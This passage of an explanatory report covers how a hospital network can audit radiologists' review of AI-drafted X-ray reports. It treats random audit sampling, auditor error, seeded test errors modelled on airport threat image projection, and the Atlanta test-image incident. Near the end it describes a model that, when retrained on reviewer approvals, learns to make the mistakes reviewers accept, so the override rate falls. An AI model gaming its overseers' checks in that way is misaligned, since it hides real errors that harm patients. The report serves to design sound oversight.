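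The calculation also requires a random sample. If radiologists choose which released films to audit, they may pick suspicious ones, and each error they find will then represent fewer than 20 errors among the released films. The network can audit some groups more heavily if it weights the errors to match. For example, if it audits half of the children's films and 5% of the adults', an error on a child's film counts as 2 and an error on an adult's counts as 20. A simple random sample of 475 films would include only about five children's films if those make up 1% of released films.

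Several films of one patient also provide less information than the same number from different patients. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty by patient or by site when cases are related in this way.

#### When reviewers or auditors are wrong

So far, the calculation assumes that the radiologists found every wrong draft among the 500 escalated films. Suppose they found only 80% of them. The 100 errors they found would then be part of a total of 125, and the trigger would have flagged 125 of 205 errors, or 61%. That is a better result for the trigger than the first calculation gave, but a worse one for escalation as a whole, which would have corrected only 100 of the 205 errors, or 49%. The network can detect these missed errors only by auditing escalated films as well as released ones.

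Auditors' mistakes have a larger effect. If auditors notice only 80% of the wrong reports, the 4 errors they found imply 5 in the sample and 100 among all released films, so the trigger's catch rate falls to 50%. If they notice every wrong report but also mark 0.5% of the correct ones as wrong, more than 2 of the 4 reports they marked would actually be correct. The trigger would then have missed about 33 errors, and its catch rate would be about 75%.

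False objections matter this much because almost all the audited reports are right. A second, independent reading of each apparent error would remove many false objections and take little work, since there are only four apparent errors. Finding the errors that auditors overlooked is harder and may have to wait for later scans or diagnoses.

The standard of proof should also be the same for escalated and released films. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up. The network would have a similar problem if it checked escalated cases with CT scans but released ones with a second look at the same X-ray. A tumour invisible on the X-ray would then count as an error only among the escalated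 cases.

### How many cases to audit

If an audit finds no errors, the error rate may still be above zero. With a true error rate of p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 600 cases and an error rate of 0.5%, that chance is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. An audit that finds no errors in 600 random cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%.

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3 / n. Bounding the rate at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audited cases with no errors, and bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the audit of 600 cases finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 0.8%.

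An upper bound of 0.5% still allows about 47 wrong reports a day among 9,500 released films. Auditing 600 films at four minutes each takes 40 hours, which is all the review time the network pays for in a day.

The network could instead audit 20 films a day for 30 days. The result would be an average for the month, so a scanner that failed in the last week might barely affect it. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the network should count the two versions separately, which leaves about 300 of the 600 films for each.

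### Seeded errors and airport baggage

Audits are slow when errors are rare, so some organisations plant errors. Airports have done this the longest, using a system called threat image projection (TIP) that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags.

A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button. If the threat is fictional, the system indicates this at once, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. They do this partly to measure performance and partly to counter the prevalence effect.

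#### What the detection rates show

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%.

Buser and colleagues compared such scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Their data covered 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million projected threats over four years at one European airport. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to find the real item, with the odds almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

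But screeners found only 79% of the real items in covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected threats. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through. The covert testers may have hidden their items better, so the gap doesn't prove that the projected threats looked fake.

Judging individual screeners requires many seeded errors. In psychology, the reliability of a score is the share of the differences between people that reflects ability rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, required 125 projected threats per screener in six months on average. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal when the score has consequences for the person, required 481. The number required grew over the four years as average scores rose towards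 the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart.

The hospital network could add 12 seeded errors a day to its 585 daily flagged films. In nine days, the whole team would have read more than 100. If radiologists caught 60% of those, the 95% range would be roughly 50% to 70%. A single radiologist who reads 50 flagged films a day would see about one seeded error a day and need months to reach 125.

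#### Can reviewers recognise them?

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. Screeners might therefore learn to recognize test images instead of bombs.

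Screeners may also recognize images they have seen before. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 images in each of two libraries and replaced at least 10% a year. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from screeners getting better and how much from their having seen the same images before.

The hospital can avoid visual flaws by changing only the draft, not the film. For example, it could pair an old film showing a confirmed pneumonia with the draft "no acute findings". The model's own past mistakes would be even more realistic. However, the network knows about those mistakes only because someone found them, so they may be easier to catch than the ones nobody has found.

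Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal this problem:

ratio = reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors / their miss rate on seeded errors

If radiologists miss 40% of the AI's own errors and 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker and the AI share blind spots. In a hospital, it could also mean that the seeded errors were too easy. Either way, the catch rate for seeded errors would overstate how well the radiologists protect patients. Calculating the ratio still requires an audit of the drafts that radiologists approved, to find the AI errors they missed.

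#### Do they change how reviewers work?

Adding seeded errors changes the task being tested. On the ordinary day, 28 of the 585 flagged drafts (4.8%) are wrong. Twelve seeded errors would raise that to 40 of 597 (6.7%), which might make radiologists slightly more alert. The network would welcome this, but it couldn't assume the same catch rate after the tests stopped.

The feedback can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. Covert tests help because they remind screeners that a threat can be real. A radiologist could make a similar mistake if she learned that a draft she had questioned wasn't a test and took that as confirmation that the draft was right.

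A high catch rate can also result from excessive suspicion, since a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every seeded error. The airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate. The hospital could mix in drafts it knows are correct and count how often radiologists reject them.

#### What happens when a test escapes

On 19 April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like a bomb. According to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, she pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test, but it did not respond. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and the incident affected at least 120 flights. Baseline identifies the image as part of the TIP programme.

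Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, argues that the screeners did their jobs but the system "was not designed to fail well", because a glitch in one machine shut down the whole airport. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) describes earlier false alarms that emptied parts of three US airports after staff logged off the machines incorrectly and archived test images appeared.

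Both failures were false alarms. At a hospital, the opposite failure would be worse, because a false "no acute findings" that entered a patient's record could send a sick child home. The network should assign each seeded case to a fictitious patient, so that no ward can respond to it, and use separate software to block the release of its report. It also needs an independent list of active tests that a supervisor can check within seconds. But a fictitious patient without earlier films or notes may be easy to recognise, so making the test safer can also make it less realistic.

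### Learning from corrections

Developers can also use the log to improve the system. When a radiologist rejects a draft, they can add the film and the radiologist's answer to the training data. They can compare the rejection rate at different scores and move the limit so that radiologists see fewer films of the kind they almost always approve.

Both uses assume the radiologist's decision is correct. Suppose radiologists catch 60% of the 28 wrong drafts on an ordinary day. The developer then receives about 17 corrections and 11 wrong drafts that radiologists approved. Training on those 11 teaches the model to repeat its errors, perhaps with more confidence.

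The override rate might then fall because the model has learned to make the kinds of mistakes that its reviewers accept. A developer who judged the update by that rate would count it as an improvement.

Moving the limit carries a similar risk. At Hospital B, 10% of the flagged drafts are wrong, but the hospital would estimate 2% from the override rate. That is below the 5% cut-off from the cost rule, so the hospital might start releasing such drafts unread.

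Missing feedback adds to the problem, since released films produce no corrections. The cautious accuracy estimate that Saketos and colleagues use for this problem is a lower bound. If all n reviewed answers at some confidence level were right, it is

q = exp(−(ln T + ln ln T) / n)

where T is the planned number of rounds, with at most one case in each. For 50,000 rounds, ten right answers out of ten give a bound of only 27%. The bound doesn't pass 95% until about 260 answers in a row have been right.

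This caution is a sensible guard against relying on too few reviews, but the reviews themselves can still be bad. For example, a radiologist who approved every output after ten seconds would supply 260 "right" answers in about 43 minutes.

Audit samples are a better source of training labels, because they include released films and the auditors read them without the AI's draft. Later diagnoses are better still where they exist. The developer should also keep a set of independently confirmed cases out of training and use it to test every new version.

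Changing the limit also requires measuring the reviewers' accuracy again. Chatrath and colleagues note that this accuracy can depend on the limit, since a stricter or looser one changes the mix of cases reviewers see. Radiologists who correct 90% of the errors on the films flagged now might do worse if a new limit sends them only the hardest ones.

### A short set of measures

The network could track seven figures each month, separately for children, for each scanner type and for each version of the model.

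| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | A sudden change in the films or the trigger | Whether the flagged drafts are wrong |
| Override rate, with reasons | How often and why radiologists change drafts | Whether the changes were right, or the approvals careful |
| Share of rejections that took effect in time | Whether radiologists can change what happens to a patient | Whether they reject the right drafts |
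| Waiting and review times | An overloaded queue, or reviews too short to be real | Whether a long review was careful |
| Error rate in audited approvals | How many errors radiologists let through | Errors that the auditors miss too |
| Error rate in audited releases | How many errors the trigger misses | Very rare errors, or errors in small groups, unless the sample is large |
| Catch rate for seeded errors | Whether radiologists notice known kinds of error | How they do on errors that nobody has thought of |

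The two audits are the most expensive items and the hardest to replace, because they are the only way to count real errors that the trigger or the radiologists missed. A network with little time could drop the seeded errors first.

The hospital should also decide in advance which results would make it act. ICO's *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests having a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system, and using manual reviews when automated decisions fall below a set tolerance. The hospital might stop releasing unread reports whenever it can't show that fewer than 1% of them are wrong. The audit that found 4 errors in 475 films would fail that test, because the upper limit on its error rate is about 2%.
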